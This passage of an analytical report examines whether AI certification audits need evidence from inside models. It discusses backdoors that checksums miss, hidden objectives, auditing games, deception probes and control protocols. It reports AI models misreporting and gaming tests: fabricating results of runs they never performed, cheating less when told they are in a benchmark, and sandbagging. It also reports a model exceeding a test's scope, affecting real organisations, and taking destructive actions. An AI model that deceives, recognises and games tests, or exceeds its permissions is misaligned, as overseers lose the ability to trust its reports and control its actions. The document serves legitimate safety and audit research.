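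SHAP divides the credit for an output among the parts of the input. For example, suppose a model rates the risk of a prompt at 0.1 without either of two suspicious phrases, 0.3 with only the first, 0.5 with only the second, and 0.9 with both. The first phrase adds 0.2 if it comes alone and 0.4 if the second is already there. SHAP gives it the average:

$$\phi_1 = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(0.3 - 0.1) + (0.9 - 0.5)\big] = 0.3.$$

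The second phrase gets 0.5 by the same calculation, and the two shares add up to the full increase of 0.8. LIME makes many slight changes to an input and fits a simple model to the responses. In their basic forms, both methods need only inputs and outputs. A provider could therefore follow CSA's examples without anyone examining the model's activations, although some other attribution methods use the model's weights.

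Under GRC-14, the auditor also verifies that the provider has documented the limits of its explanations and disclosed them to customers. CSA's example of such a limit is "opaque deep learning layers", which describes nearly all of a large language model. A provider would probably meet the control by running a standard attribution tool and stating in its model card (the document that describes a model to its users) that nobody can fully explain the model's internal processing. The disclosure would be honest and useful to a buyer, but it would contain no finding about the model's internals.

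Accountants on the SOC 2 route again face a measurement problem, because CSA provides no scale for the "degree of explainability". They can confirm that a provider evaluated it and recorded the result, but not that a rating such as "moderate" is accurate.

The word "interpretability" appears under GRC-07, the control on legal and regulatory obligations, which gives model interpretability and fairness assessments as an example of a process that should take those obligations into account. CSA does not define such an assessment or say what it should find. The control after GRC-14 covers human supervision and has no step about explanations.

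### Weights and hidden behaviour

The matrix has a model security domain with 13 controls. It mostly refers to weights as valuable files that someone might steal or alter. The following table covers the controls that concern explanations, weights or hidden behaviour, and those that mention test results or limits.

| Control | What the auditor looks for | What it asks for |
|---|---|---|
| GRC-13, explainability requirement | A stated degree of explainability and a way to choose algorithms by it | Procedure |
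| GRC-14, explainability evaluation | A standard evaluation before release, with its limits disclosed | Procedure and a documented result |
| MDS-02, artifact scanning | Scan reports on model files and proof of repairs | Procedure and result |
| MDS-05, documentation validation | A check that the model card matches the current model | Procedure, with success criteria that CSA leaves open |
| MDS-06, adversarial attack analysis | A threat assessment for each model, including data poisoning | Procedure |
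| MDS-07, model hardening | Test results showing that defences reduce the identified weaknesses | Result, without a pass mark |
| MDS-08, integrity checks | Checksums of saved models that match the originals | Result with an exact threshold |
| MDS-09, model signing | A signature on each model, verified before deployment | Procedure and an exact result |
| MDS-10, continuous monitoring | Baselines and acceptable limits for performance | Threshold, which the provider sets |
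| MDS-12, open models | A risk assessment for models with public weights, and protective measures | Procedure |

MDS-08 is the control an auditor can check most exactly. A checksum is a short code computed from a file, and with a strong algorithm even a change to a single weight produces a different code. Any auditor with the file can repeat the calculation and get the same answer. But a checksum doesn't reveal a backdoor, a hidden response to a trigger, that was added during training. For example, an attacker could slip examples into the training data that teach the model to write insecure code whenever a certain phrase appears in the prompt. If the provider records the checksum after training, every later check will succeed because the backdoor was already in the file.

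Neither the governance nor the model security domain mentions backdoors by name. Under MDS-06, the auditor reviews how the provider identifies opportunities for data poisoning, and DSP-21, a control in the data domain, covers checks on data sources and dataset anomalies. These steps can reduce the chance that a backdoor gets into a model, but they give the auditor no method for checking whether a finished model contains one. A provider could offer an interpretability analysis under MDS-06 or MDS-07, but the auditor would have to decide without guidance how much it proves.

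### Whether the auditor, or the software, could judge a finding

AIS-15 comes closest to a claim about a model's internals. It requires mechanisms that let the model clearly distinguish a user's instructions from data and from the system's instructions. The auditor examines design choices, such as special tokens that mark who is speaking and changes to the attention mechanism, the part of the model that relates words to one another. The auditor also tries to defeat these mechanisms, for instance by hiding system-like commands in a user's message, and assesses how the model responds.

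A probe could add to this by testing whether the activations carry different signals for the two kinds of instruction. But even a score of 99% would not show that the model acts on those signals, so the auditor's own attacks are better evidence for this control.

None of the guidelines on audit, application security, change control, governance or model security includes criteria for judging a finding about a model's internals, such as which checks a probe has to pass, how many analysts should agree on a circuit, or what would confirm a feature label. CSA asks auditors to use professional judgment and keep up with current practice. This is reasonable in a fast-moving field, but it works less well where specialists disagree, as they do about circuits.

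MDS-05 could still bring the probe's 96% figure into the audit if the provider puts it in its model card. The auditor would then have to assess whether the card is consistent with the model, and inspect the scope, test environment and success criteria of the provider's validation. A careful auditor might ask for the test to be run again, but the guidelines would also support accepting a signed validation record.

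Automated scoring is further from the evidence because Valid-AI-ted works from the questionnaire answers. It can flag a provider that reports a detection rate without describing the test prompts, but it cannot verify the rate from the text. Security Today's *Cloud Security Alliance Brings AI-Assisted Auditing to Cloud Computing* (2025) reports that companies using the original cloud version receive a private report with scores for each question, and that CSA members can resubmit without limit and others up to ten times. The feedback may lead a company to fix a weak control or only to describe it better, and the badge is the same in either case.

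Cloud Security Alliance's *Valid-AI-ted* describes a future registry that continuously draws evidence from system settings, audit logs and monitoring feeds, with the Valid-AI-ted tool applying the rules. Such a system could confirm every day that the probe was running and that staff had answered its alarms. It could not calculate the miss rate from those logs, because an attack that the probe misses leaves no alarm. To measure it, someone would have to supply requests with known labels, as in the fault tests under CCC-07.

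The registry is also starting to include evidence from outside the matrix. Since July 2026, listed companies have been able to display certificates under AIUC-1, the standard for AI agents (Lagonsin, 2026, *Cloud Security Alliance adds AIUC-1 to STAR Registry*). Buyers can learn from a certificate that a third party assessed the company's agents, which they cannot learn from a Level 1 questionnaire. In April, a nonprofit spun out of CSA announced an annex on catastrophic risk. According to Security Boulevard, the annex targets failures that the matrix does not yet fully address, including autonomous system behaviour and loss of human oversight. A model that behaves well in tests while pursuing a hidden objective would be a failure of this kind, and neither a checksum nor a test record would reveal it.

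## The case for requiring evidence from inside the model

Some researchers argue that no amount of testing from outside can show that a model is free of hidden objectives and planted backdoors. They conclude that someone has to examine the model's weights or activations before it can be certified as free of them.

### Why a clean test record cannot show absence

In the earlier example of a backdoor, a phrase makes a model write insecure code. An auditor tries a million coding prompts without the phrase and gets only secure code, the same result a model without the backdoor would have given. More prompts would hardly help, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about $3 \times 10^{23}$ different five-token phrases.

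A hidden objective can be even harder to find, because the model may detect that it is being tested. The auditor could then recreate the situation in which the model misbehaves in ordinary use and still see nothing wrong.

Bayes' rule makes the argument exact. Let $H$ mean that the model has the hidden property and $R$ that the test record is clean. Then

$$\frac{P(H \mid R)}{P(\text{not } H \mid R)} = \frac{P(R \mid H)}{P(R \mid \text{not } H)} \times \frac{P(H)}{P(\text{not } H)}.$$

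If a model that has the property hides it perfectly, a clean test record is equally likely whether or not the property is present. The likelihood ratio is 1, and an auditor who began with a 10% suspicion still has a 10% suspicion after the test. Suppose instead that an internal examination finds the property in 80% of the models that have it and raises a false alarm for 5% of those that don't. A clean result then has a likelihood ratio of 0.20/0.95, which lowers the auditor's suspicion from 10% to about 2.3%.

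If two models of the same design would respond differently to some input for reasons other than chance, their weights must differ somewhere, so such an examination always has something to find. But existing methods may not be able to find it. The 2.3% figure is also only as reliable as the estimates of 80% and 5% used to calculate it.

Current models vary in how close they come to perfect hiding. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the online author peralice (2026) put Anthropic's model Fable 5.2 in an environment that tempts models to cheat, and it cheated in 34% of runs. When the prompt began with a line stating that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. The same line made little difference for the previous version, Fable 5.1 (57% against 53%). The author did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative. If the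 result holds, an auditor who announced the test would have recorded about a fifth as much cheating as one who did not.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested the hacking skills of Anthropic's model Mythos 5. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the scope of the test and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Newer models behaved better. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports an October 2026 dispute between the company and the institute about the reason, which could be improved training or awareness of being tested. Only improved training would reassure a customer, but either would lead to good behaviour in the test.

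### Access levels and the audit gap

The argument builds on 2024 work by Casper and colleagues on auditors' access to models. They describe grey-box access, which gives an auditor some internal information, such as certain activations or next-word probabilities, and place it between black-box and white-box access. Outside-the-box access covers the material around the model: documentation, source code, training data and the developer's test results.

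White-box access also allows fine-tuning, or further training, which can bring out a model's dormant capabilities. Only outside-the-box access lets an auditor examine the training data, and ISO/IEC 42001 and SOC 2 auditors mainly work with this kind of access.

Casper and colleagues also warn that developers who know the black-box tests in advance can change the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw. Google took the opposite view in 2021, when it told EU lawmakers that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than access to its source code, such as testing its inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated.

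*Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) applies the access levels to laws and voluntary codes. For each instrument $i$, it compares the access that the accepted evidence assumes, $A_i$, with the access that independent examiners can routinely get, $V_i$. The audit gap is the distance from $V_i$ up to $A_i$. An instrument is rated green if there is no gap, amber if special access arrangements could close the gap, and red if closing it would take access that examiners do not have at scale today.

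Their inventory has 21 rows: 17 instruments adopted since 2019 in 13 jurisdictions, and four more for comparison. It does not include any of the certification schemes. No instrument is fully green. Singapore's AI Verify comes closest, because many of its claims concern things that outsiders can measure, such as bias and robustness. Three rows are red: a group of articles in the EU's AI Act that includes human oversight, California's SB-53, and the vetoed Californian bill SB-1047. (The text counts four, apparently because it lists SB-1047 twice.)

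The ratings need caution because Seth and Sankarapu checked only four of the 21 rows against the original legal texts. The red rating for SB-53 also doesn't follow from their own definition. That law accepts a company's reports on its own models, which assume no more than behavioural tests and documents. The rating makes sense only if $A_i$ comes from what they read the law as presupposing about hidden objectives and loss of control. The inventory is therefore more useful as evidence that laws imply more than their paperwork can prove than as a measure of auditors' access.

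Documents and interviews are enough to check a management system, which is what an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers, but they would not be enough for a certificate that covered the model's hidden properties.

Seth and Sankarapu call a safety claim fragile if independent parties cannot reproducibly check it under comparable conditions, or if the evidence has the wrong structure to support it. A fragile claim may still be true. If a provider advertises a probe with a 96% detection rate but keeps the test prompts secret, its claim is fragile for the first reason. A claim that a model has no hidden objective, based on a clean red-team report, is fragile for the second reason, even if other laboratories can repeat the red-teaming.

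Seth and Sankarapu consider behavioural tests sufficient for establishing limits on bias and robustness and for showing that a capability is present, but not for showing that hidden objectives or deception are absent. They regard interpretability as necessary "but not yet sufficient" for showing such absence, and they propose a voluntary pilot to find out how far outside examiners can reproduce internal findings. One result that would change their minds is evaluators routinely catching hidden objectives before release without any internal evidence.

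In an earlier paper, *Interpretability as Alignment*, Sengupta, Seth and Sankarapu (2025) propose that developers design models with separable parts and "audit hooks" that write unalterable logs linking each decision to the circuits behind it. A certifier could then run the same intervention test on every new version and check whether a safety-relevant circuit still worked the same way. This would suit a three-year certificate much better than a single examination in the first year. Sengupta and colleagues acknowledge that such constraints reduce capability somewhat and that current methods do not scale to the largest models. They also warn of "explanation theater", persuasive accounts of a model that fail under scrutiny. Both papers come from one company laboratory, Lexsi Labs, and share two authors, so their agreement is not independent support.

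### Experiments with planted secrets

The best evidence that internal access helps comes from experiments in which researchers plant a secret in a model and ask others to find it. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers, and then to conceal this objective. Four teams investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. Three found the objective (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, *AuditBench*, 2026). These teams' techniques included sparse autoencoders, behavioural attacks and searches of the training data.

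Seth and Sankarapu stress that the teams with interpretability tools clearly outperformed a team that had no access to the data. Because the winning teams had both the tools and the data, the comparison suggests that deep access as a whole is worth having, but not how much of the success came from looking at activations. The game also involved only one model and four teams, and according to Seth and Sankarapu, Marks and colleagues point out that the conditions were unusually favourable. In a later game, Taylor and colleagues (2025) asked teams to identify models that deliberately underperformed on tests, and black-box access was not enough.

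Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human teams with an AI agent so that they could repeat the exercise thousands of times. They trained copies of a 70-billion-parameter open model to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. They instilled each behaviour through either example conversations or documents describing it, and used one of two methods to train each model not to confess. These combinations produced 56 models. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and ended every run with ten guesses. A run counted as a success if any guess was right.

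The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat alone and in 58.0% with the best tool. That was a black-box tool in which a second model wrote many varied text openings and the target continued them outside the usual chat format. Tools that read or changed activations raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group of models. On models with the stronger training against confession, the agent did slightly worse with these tools than with chat alone.

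In one case, a sparse autoencoder helped the agent find a hidden bias against AI regulation. The agent found the bias in one of 16 runs by chat, and in eight of 16 when the autoencoder showed it features related to AI governance. However, two of the black-box tools found the same bias in 15 of 16 runs.

These results weaken the premise that a model can hide perfectly. The models rarely confessed, but their behaviour under unusual prompting often revealed what they were hiding, so a clean result from a good black-box investigation is some evidence that nothing is hidden. That evidence is too weak to support a claim of absence, since even the best tool failed in 42% of runs. On the hardest group, the average success rate across tools was 22.2%, and no tool beat ordinary chat by more than about two percentage points. Some of these black-box tools also need more access than a customer has, because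 the provider must let the auditor write the start of the model's answer or bypass the chat format.

A certifier cannot use the benchmark to estimate the rate of false alarms on clean models, because every model had a hidden behaviour and the agent always had to guess. The agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, also often failed to use good evidence. When the autoencoder showed features about the input and output formats of programming contests, the agent asked general questions about coding and missed that the model was hard-coding the answers to tests. A stronger investigator might get more out of the same internal tools. But Sheshadri and colleagues caution that their narrow training may leave unusually clear traces, so real hidden objectives could be harder to find.

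Probes for deception have produced stronger results. In *Detecting strategic deception using linear probes* (2025), Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues fitted a probe to tell a model's honest responses from deceptive ones, and tested it on realistic cases of concealment. Seth and Sankarapu report AUROC scores of 0.96 to 0.999 for this work. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen deceptive response scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of honest responses, the probe caught 95% to 99% of the deceptive ones. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues still judged this performance too weak to be a robust defence against deception.

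The probe is also difficult to use as evidence for an absence claim, because it detects deception only in responses the model actually gives. If a model recognises the test and answers honestly throughout, the probe has nothing to flag, and the auditor again has only a clean test record. Such a probe seems better suited to monitoring a model in use than to certifying it beforehand.

Later work also shows how signals about honesty can mislead. Sheshadri and colleagues tried to make target models more honest by adding the difference in activations between honest and dishonest responses. The models then often admitted to misalignment they did not have, the agent followed these false leads, and its success rate fell from 35.5% to 22.3%. This does not refute the deception probe, which reads activations without changing them, but it suggests that a direction in the activations that separates honest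 from dishonest examples may also represent something else.

### Internal analysis in system cards

Anthropic already publishes findings from inside its commercial models. *White-Box Interpretability* reports that Anthropic's analysis of Mythos Preview found a feature labelled "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" that became active as the model proposed emptying files instead of deleting them. Anthropic's June 2026 card said that Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions for a user's benefit, and that internal analyses indicated the model was aware these actions were transgressive.

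Anthropic's September 2026 *System Card* for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 gives the fullest account. The company used a natural language autoencoder, which describes the activation at a single token in words. A Claude-based investigator used this tool to read transcripts and looked for places where the descriptions differed from what the model had written. Claude then grouped the findings into patterns, and people reviewed them. The card lists ten of these patterns.

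In one example, the model rewrote a browser game's computer opponent in a session where it could not run code, then reported that in its runs the second version "wins decisively". At those words, the tool's descriptions included "inventing a narrative of having run the experiment". The transcript alone shows that the model had run nothing. The internal analysis adds evidence that the model knowingly made up the result rather than making a mistake, which matters to an auditor judging honesty. In another example, the model gave careful answers to an emotionally dependent user over many simulated months, while the descriptions repeatedly referred to the conversation as a graded exercise, even though its text did not mention graders.

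Anthropic concludes that none of the ten patterns indicates a significant misalignment concern, but an auditor would find it hard to use the analysis as evidence about the product. All the activations came from an early snapshot, not the version customers use, and monitoring had already flagged most of the transcripts as concerning. The analysis can therefore show that a pattern occurs, but not how common it is in the released model. A trained network also generated the descriptions, and *White-Box Interpretability* notes that one technique used on Mythos Preview may invent content.

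The online author cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, reports from the November card for Mythos 5.2 that 43% of the model's audit transcripts scored 6 or higher out of 10 for evaluation awareness, against 32% to 36% for three earlier models. A score of 6 means that the internal readouts connect awareness of a test to a concrete choice by the model. cheema objects that the card gives little or no indication of whether this awareness made the behaviour better or worse, or by how much. The size of that effect is the most important number for someone deciding how far to trust the behavioural results.

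With white-box access, an analyst can suppress the activations that represent "this is a test" and see whether the model's behaviour changes. An unofficial summary, longform.social's *Claude Opus 4.7 System Card*, reports that Anthropic did this with an earlier model, Opus 4.7, and that deceptive behaviour rose by more than it had in previous models. If the summary is accurate, this is the most direct support for requiring internal evidence, because the intervention revealed a problem that ordinary tests had understated.

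Outsiders have checked other parts of Anthropic's work, though Anthropic ran most of the evaluations of the September models itself. METR (2026), an independent evaluator, assessed whether Mythos 5.1 could speed up AI research. It relied mainly on information from Anthropic, plus ten business days of access through the company's programming interface. Anthropic could review and edit the published summary. METR could read the model's written reasoning, but that interface does not expose activations, so METR could not have repeated the internal analysis. For Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) again worked from interface access and information from the company.

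The UK institute would have been another candidate. *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026) reports that Anthropic left the institute out of pre-release testing for the first time. The institute returned for the next model, but the section list in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) shows its tests under a different heading from the white-box analysis. The Norwegian research institute Simula reviewed the June card, but its *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* assesses how transparent and verifiable the document is, not the model. Under the PCAOB's standards of reliability, the internal findings are still a company's material about its own product.

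### Security claims a certificate might carry

A certificate's wording determines whether it needs internal evidence. The following table extends Seth and Sankarapu's division of claims to statements about a model that a security certificate could contain.

| Claim on the certificate | What behavioural tests can establish | What internal evidence could add |
|---|---|---|
| The model refuses at least 95% of a named set of attack prompts | The claim itself, if the auditor runs the set | Nothing the claim requires |
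| The model can find vulnerabilities in source code | The claim itself, from a few confirmed finds | Nothing the claim requires |
| The model did not hold back on tests of dangerous capabilities | The scores it reached | Signs of ability that the scores do not reflect |
| The model has no hidden objective | No sign of one appeared in the tests | Signs of the objective, or of awareness of the test |
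| The model contains no planted backdoor | None of the tested inputs set one off | Traces of training that nobody can account for |

Developers already make cautious claims of absence. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely" in the models it covers. It bases this on experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, the alignment assessment and a review of the actual training processes, and it lists evaluation awareness among the limitations. In the September card, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from very low to low because of incidents in cybersecurity evaluations, which are evidence from behaviour rather than activations.

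The most promising internal methods for finding a backdoor do not require guessing its trigger. Sheshadri and colleagues cite work by Minder and colleagues (2025) in which an AI agent compared a model's activations before and after fine-tuning. The agent inferred the subject of the fine-tuning significantly more accurately than agents that only prompted the model. If a provider fine-tunes a model for customer service and the comparison points to computer security, the auditor has a reason to search the training data for that subject and to try prompts about it. The comparison requires white-box access to both versions of the model, and the search requires outside-the-box access to the data. The comparison would help much less if the attacker had put the backdoor examples in the original training data, because there would be no clean earlier version to compare against.

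Even a thorough search would not justify the words "contains no backdoor". A certificate could more defensibly state that examiners with white-box access searched a named version of the model by named methods and found no backdoors, and give the share of planted backdoors that those methods had found in comparable models. The strength of the evidence would then depend mostly on that share, which depends heavily on which models count as comparable. Across the tools that Sheshadri and colleagues tried on hidden behaviours, the average success rate was 51.3% on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest. A provider free to choose the comparison could therefore more than double its figure without improving the search.

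## The case for keeping to process records and behavioural tests

An auditor has a good reason to leave a detection figure out of the certificate if the provider can double it by choosing which models to compare against. Opponents of using interpretability findings as audit evidence think auditors should keep to process records and behavioural tests. They can start from the fact that existing certificates cover organisations, and that organisations cause many of the failures. They don't need to claim that records and tests reveal everything about a model.

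Manimbo attributes many AI failures to organisational weaknesses, such as unclear accountability and a lack of monitoring, rather than to algorithms alone. The unchecked status reports in Teleport's example are consistent with this, and a circuit analysis would not have helped. But Manimbo's firm sells ISO/IEC 42001 audits, and the article includes no figures on how common such failures are.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues in more detail for auditing the company as a whole. It warns of "abstraction errors", in which an auditor is right about one component and wrongly extends the conclusion to the company. For example, a provider may run internal research models with wider permissions than the public product. A new tool or a looser filter can also change how dangerous a service is, even if the model stays the same. Auditors who examine one version's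 activations are very prone to this error, but so are those who test the behaviour of a single model.

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to look inside the model eventually, and they propose four assurance levels. The lowest takes a few weeks and relies mainly on black-box access, much like METR's reviews of Anthropic's models, and they judged it achievable in January 2026. The third includes white-box access to all of a company's models over several years, which they considered not yet technically or organisationally feasible. Their work therefore supports using behavioural tests and company records as a starting point.

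Buyers also need to compare vendors. A bank choosing between three assistants can send all of them the same 1,000 attack prompts and compare the refusal rates. It cannot compare a feature labelled "avoiding suspicion" in one model with anything in the other two, because each model's sparse autoencoder learns its own set of features. Auditors also have to be consistent. In Accountancy Age's *UK moves to regulate AI audit ‘wild west’ with first global standard* (2025), a director of the standards body BSI warns of "radically different levels of assessment" by unchecked providers.

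Behavioural results are comparable only if everyone follows the same procedure, and so far few do. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of research on AI system audits, found that fewer than 5% of the studies refer to an established standard or certification. Over 66% of the audits were concepts or proposals, so the figure describes a young research field better than accredited certifiers. Small differences in procedure can also change results substantially. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) cites a UK AI Security Institute test of sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Scores differed by 24 percentage points depending on whether users phrased their prompts as questions.

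### Auditing a loan model from the outside

*AI Assurance strategies for black box models*, published in the Dutch IT auditing journal Compact in September 2025, argues that auditors can assess opaque AI systems without waiting for a dedicated standard. It recommends a risk-based approach in which the auditor defines the scope and criteria, analyses the risks, and chooses procedures to match. Qualitative procedures examine how the company develops, governs and monitors the system. Quantitative procedures test the system's behaviour directly.

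The worked example is SmartLoan-App, a fictional system that calculates a credit risk score from an applicant's income, expenses, debts and payment behaviour. Depending on the score, it approves the loan, rejects it or refers it to staff. The EU's AI Act classes such systems as high-risk. Compact picks three criteria and gives a qualitative and a quantitative procedure for each.

| Criterion | Evidence about the company | Evidence about the system |
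|---|---|---|
| Fairness | Fairness policies, rules for training data, documented steps against bias | Approval rates by gender or age in a sample dataset |
| Reliability | Monitoring logs with error rates and limits for drift | Scores and decisions when the auditor enters earlier applications again |
| Security | Access controls, encryption rules and separation of user roles | Five to ten data operations, checked for correct encryption and masking |

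To measure fairness, the auditor can use the statistical parity difference, which is the approval rate in one group minus the rate in another. Suppose the system approves 62% of 200 men and 54% of 200 women. The difference is 8 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about −2 to 18, so the sample is too small to show whether there is a gap. With the same approval rates and 2,000 applicants in each group, the interval would narrow to between 5 and 11 points. An auditor can therefore work out how large a sample is needed. The measure does not show whether a real gap of 8 points is unjustified, and Compact sets no limit.

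To test reliability, the auditor also recalculates some decisions by hand from the company's rules and thresholds. This can confirm the last step, from score to decision, but nobody can calculate a large model's score by hand. Entering the same application twice can show that the system is consistent, but not that its results are correct.

None of this requires access to the model's internals. A company can even find explanations for customers by varying the inputs, because these explanations are counterfactuals, such as telling an applicant that an income €500 higher would have secured the loan.

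The Compact article says auditors should state whether the system met the criteria at the time, disclose any limits on their access and avoid implying certainty about future behaviour. It also says that reviews of controls and documents support only limited assurance, while direct tests of the system can support reasonable assurance. This distinction makes sense for a conclusion about the system itself. SOC 2 examiners do give reasonable assurance on the basis of control tests, but their opinion is about the controls.

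SmartLoan is fictional, so the example shows that an auditor can plan such an audit, but not that the audit would catch a faulty model. SmartLoan is also a relatively easy case because it has three possible decisions and a well-defined group of applicants, whereas a general language model can produce any text for any purpose.

### The penetration-test comparison

Security auditors already accept evidence from tests whose results depend heavily on the tester. In a penetration test, a specialist attacks a system with the owner's permission and reports its weaknesses. In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025), ten professionals tested the same university network of about 8,000 machines and were each asked to spend at least ten hours on it. Together they found 49 distinct, valid vulnerabilities. Most participants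 found the same two, but most of the others were each found by only one or two people.

The ten testers each made between 3 and 13 valid findings, 69 in total. On average, only 1.4 testers found each vulnerability, and even the most productive testers missed almost three-quarters of the vulnerabilities. The size of the network probably explains part of the low overlap, and testers would probably overlap more on a smaller target. Lin and colleagues also gave extra credit for technically complex attacks, which may have drawn testers away from the obvious weaknesses.

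A penetration test report shows an auditor that a qualified person tested a stated part of the system on a given date. Together with repair tickets and a retest, it also shows that the company fixed what the tester found. The auditor does not conclude from the report that the system has no other weaknesses.

Auditors could accept interpretability work on the same terms today. The Cloud Security Alliance's guidelines already list explainability tests alongside red teaming, and a provider can adopt an internal review as its own control under ISO/IEC 42001. The auditor would check the model version, the scope, the analyst's qualifications and what the provider did about each finding. That is a strong argument against excluding interpretability merely because two analysts find different things.

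The comparison is weaker for the findings themselves. If one tester breaks in through a flaw that nine others missed, the flaw is still real, and the others can repeat the attack. Their nine reports were incomplete but did not contradict the tenth, whereas Mahale's circuit analyses contradicted one another.

Repairs based on interpretability findings are also harder to verify than software fixes. After a software fix, the tester repeats the attack and confirms that it fails. If an analyst reports a feature labelled "avoiding suspicion", the provider could retrain the model until the feature no longer activates, but the model might still behave as before.

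The terms of a penetration test suit internal findings best when those findings lead to behaviour that others can reproduce. In experiments by Sheshadri and colleagues, a sparse autoencoder helped to reveal a model's bias against AI regulation. A second examiner could confirm the bias by asking the model about regulation, and the provider could ask the same questions after retraining. The auditor would then have a behavioural finding and would not need to decide whether the autoencoder feature was labelled correctly.

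### The audit expectation gap

A provider with such a process record might tell customers that its certified procedures include searching the model's internals for signs of deception. An auditor would read this as a description of a procedure, but a customer might conclude that an expert had looked inside the model and found it honest.

Accountants call this kind of difference the audit expectation gap. *Fraud and Going Concern in an Audit of Financial Statements*, a discussion paper from the IAASB, the board that writes international auditing standards, describes it as the difference between what users expect from an audit and what an audit really is. The expectation gap has a longer history than Seth and Sankarapu's "audit gap", which concerns examiners' access rather than users' beliefs.

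The IAASB divides the expectation gap into three components. The customer's mistake belongs to the knowledge gap, where the public misunderstands what auditors do. A performance gap arises where auditors fall short of a standard because its requirements are unclear or open to different readings. The term "explainability tests" could easily cause such a gap, since one auditor might accept a SHAP chart and another might expect an analysis of activations. The evolution gap covers areas where audits need to change to meet public demand or keep up with technology. An example is a customer who fully understands the certificate but wants assurance about hidden objectives, which no scheme offers.

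AI certification already has an expectation gap, even without interpretability evidence. ICAEW, the institute for chartered accountants in England and Wales, quotes its head of tech policy in *New standard for firms certifying AI management systems* (2025) as saying that ISO/IEC 42006 applies to one specific audit and does not cover all AI assurance, "as can sometimes be assumed". *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (2026) points out that a system can satisfy every requirement of ISO/IEC 42001 without anyone having demonstrated good outcomes.

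Adding interpretability records would probably widen the gap, because an examination of a model's internals sounds more conclusive than a test of its answers. The simplest remedy is to say in the same sentence that the auditor checked whether the review took place, not whether its conclusions were correct. Supporters of the present system could reasonably ask what buyers would gain from a statement that needs such a warning. Buyers would at least learn which providers do this work, which matters if it sometimes uncovers problems that the provider then fixes.

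### Limits on risk instead of proof of absence

Supporters of behavioural tests also have an answer to the objection that tests never prove absence. Buyers can often manage with a low limit on how frequently something goes wrong. If a model fails on each request with probability $p$, the chance of seeing no failure in $n$ independent requests is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

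An auditor who draws 3,000 requests at random from real use and finds no failures can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.1%. For a service with a million requests a day, that allows up to about 1,000 failures daily. This rate may be acceptable if the failures are clumsy summaries, but not if they are deleted databases.

A safety case uses such limits. It is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. For the provider in the opening case, the main claim might be that its model adds little to the risk of cyberattacks. Supporting claims could be that the model refuses most attack requests, that the probe catches most of the rest, and that staff block the accounts involved within an hour. Test results and logs would support each claim, and a reader could see which one fails if attackers learn to evade the probe.

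Some safety cases do not depend on the model's intentions. Seth and Sankarapu discuss proposals for "control" protocols, which limit the risk from a deployed model whether or not it is misaligned. For example, a company could require a person to approve every command that deletes data. An auditor can test that rule by submitting such commands without approval. Control protocols suit security certification well because auditors are used to testing controls.

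Advocates point to aviation and medical devices, where regulators act on evidence about probabilities. Seth and Sankarapu accept behavioural evidence for limits on robustness but not for claims that something is absent. They reply that engineers know comparatively well how aircraft and medical devices fail, and that physics or chemistry limits the conditions in which these products operate. Advanced AI models do not yet have such limits. They also reply that control protocols protect only as long as they hold, and that laws often concern the model itself. The point about laws applies less to ISO/IEC 42001 and SOC 2, which do not require a claim about hidden objectives.

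### Models that recognise tests

The 0.1% limit applies to real use only if the model behaves the same way there as in the test. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026), co-written by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, tested whether 12 models could tell records of tests from records of real use. The models' AUROC scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. Within each of the three commercial model families, the newest model scored highest. But the researchers asked each model to make the distinction, so the scores don't measure how often models make it unasked or change their behaviour as a result.

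Unprompted recognition seems to be less common. Vishwarupe and colleagues report that Anthropic found signs of test recognition in a model's activations on about 26% of problems in a coding benchmark, 16% of cases in a test for destructive behaviour, and under 1% of real conversations. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) found that models very rarely mentioned being tested, though they may recognise a test without saying so.

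Evidence is mixed on how reasoning about being tested affects a model's behaviour. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Knecht and colleagues in which reasoning models' remarks about being tested had little effect on what they did. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites other research in which such remarks often accompanied safer behaviour, and experiments in which the size and direction of the effect varied between models. The most direct evidence comes from OpenAI and Apollo Research, an independent evaluator. Covert misbehaviour increased when the researchers suppressed a model's reasoning about being tested and decreased when they added such reasoning.

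Vishwarupe and colleagues measure the problem with what they call the Evaluation Differential,

$$ED = P_T - P_D,$$

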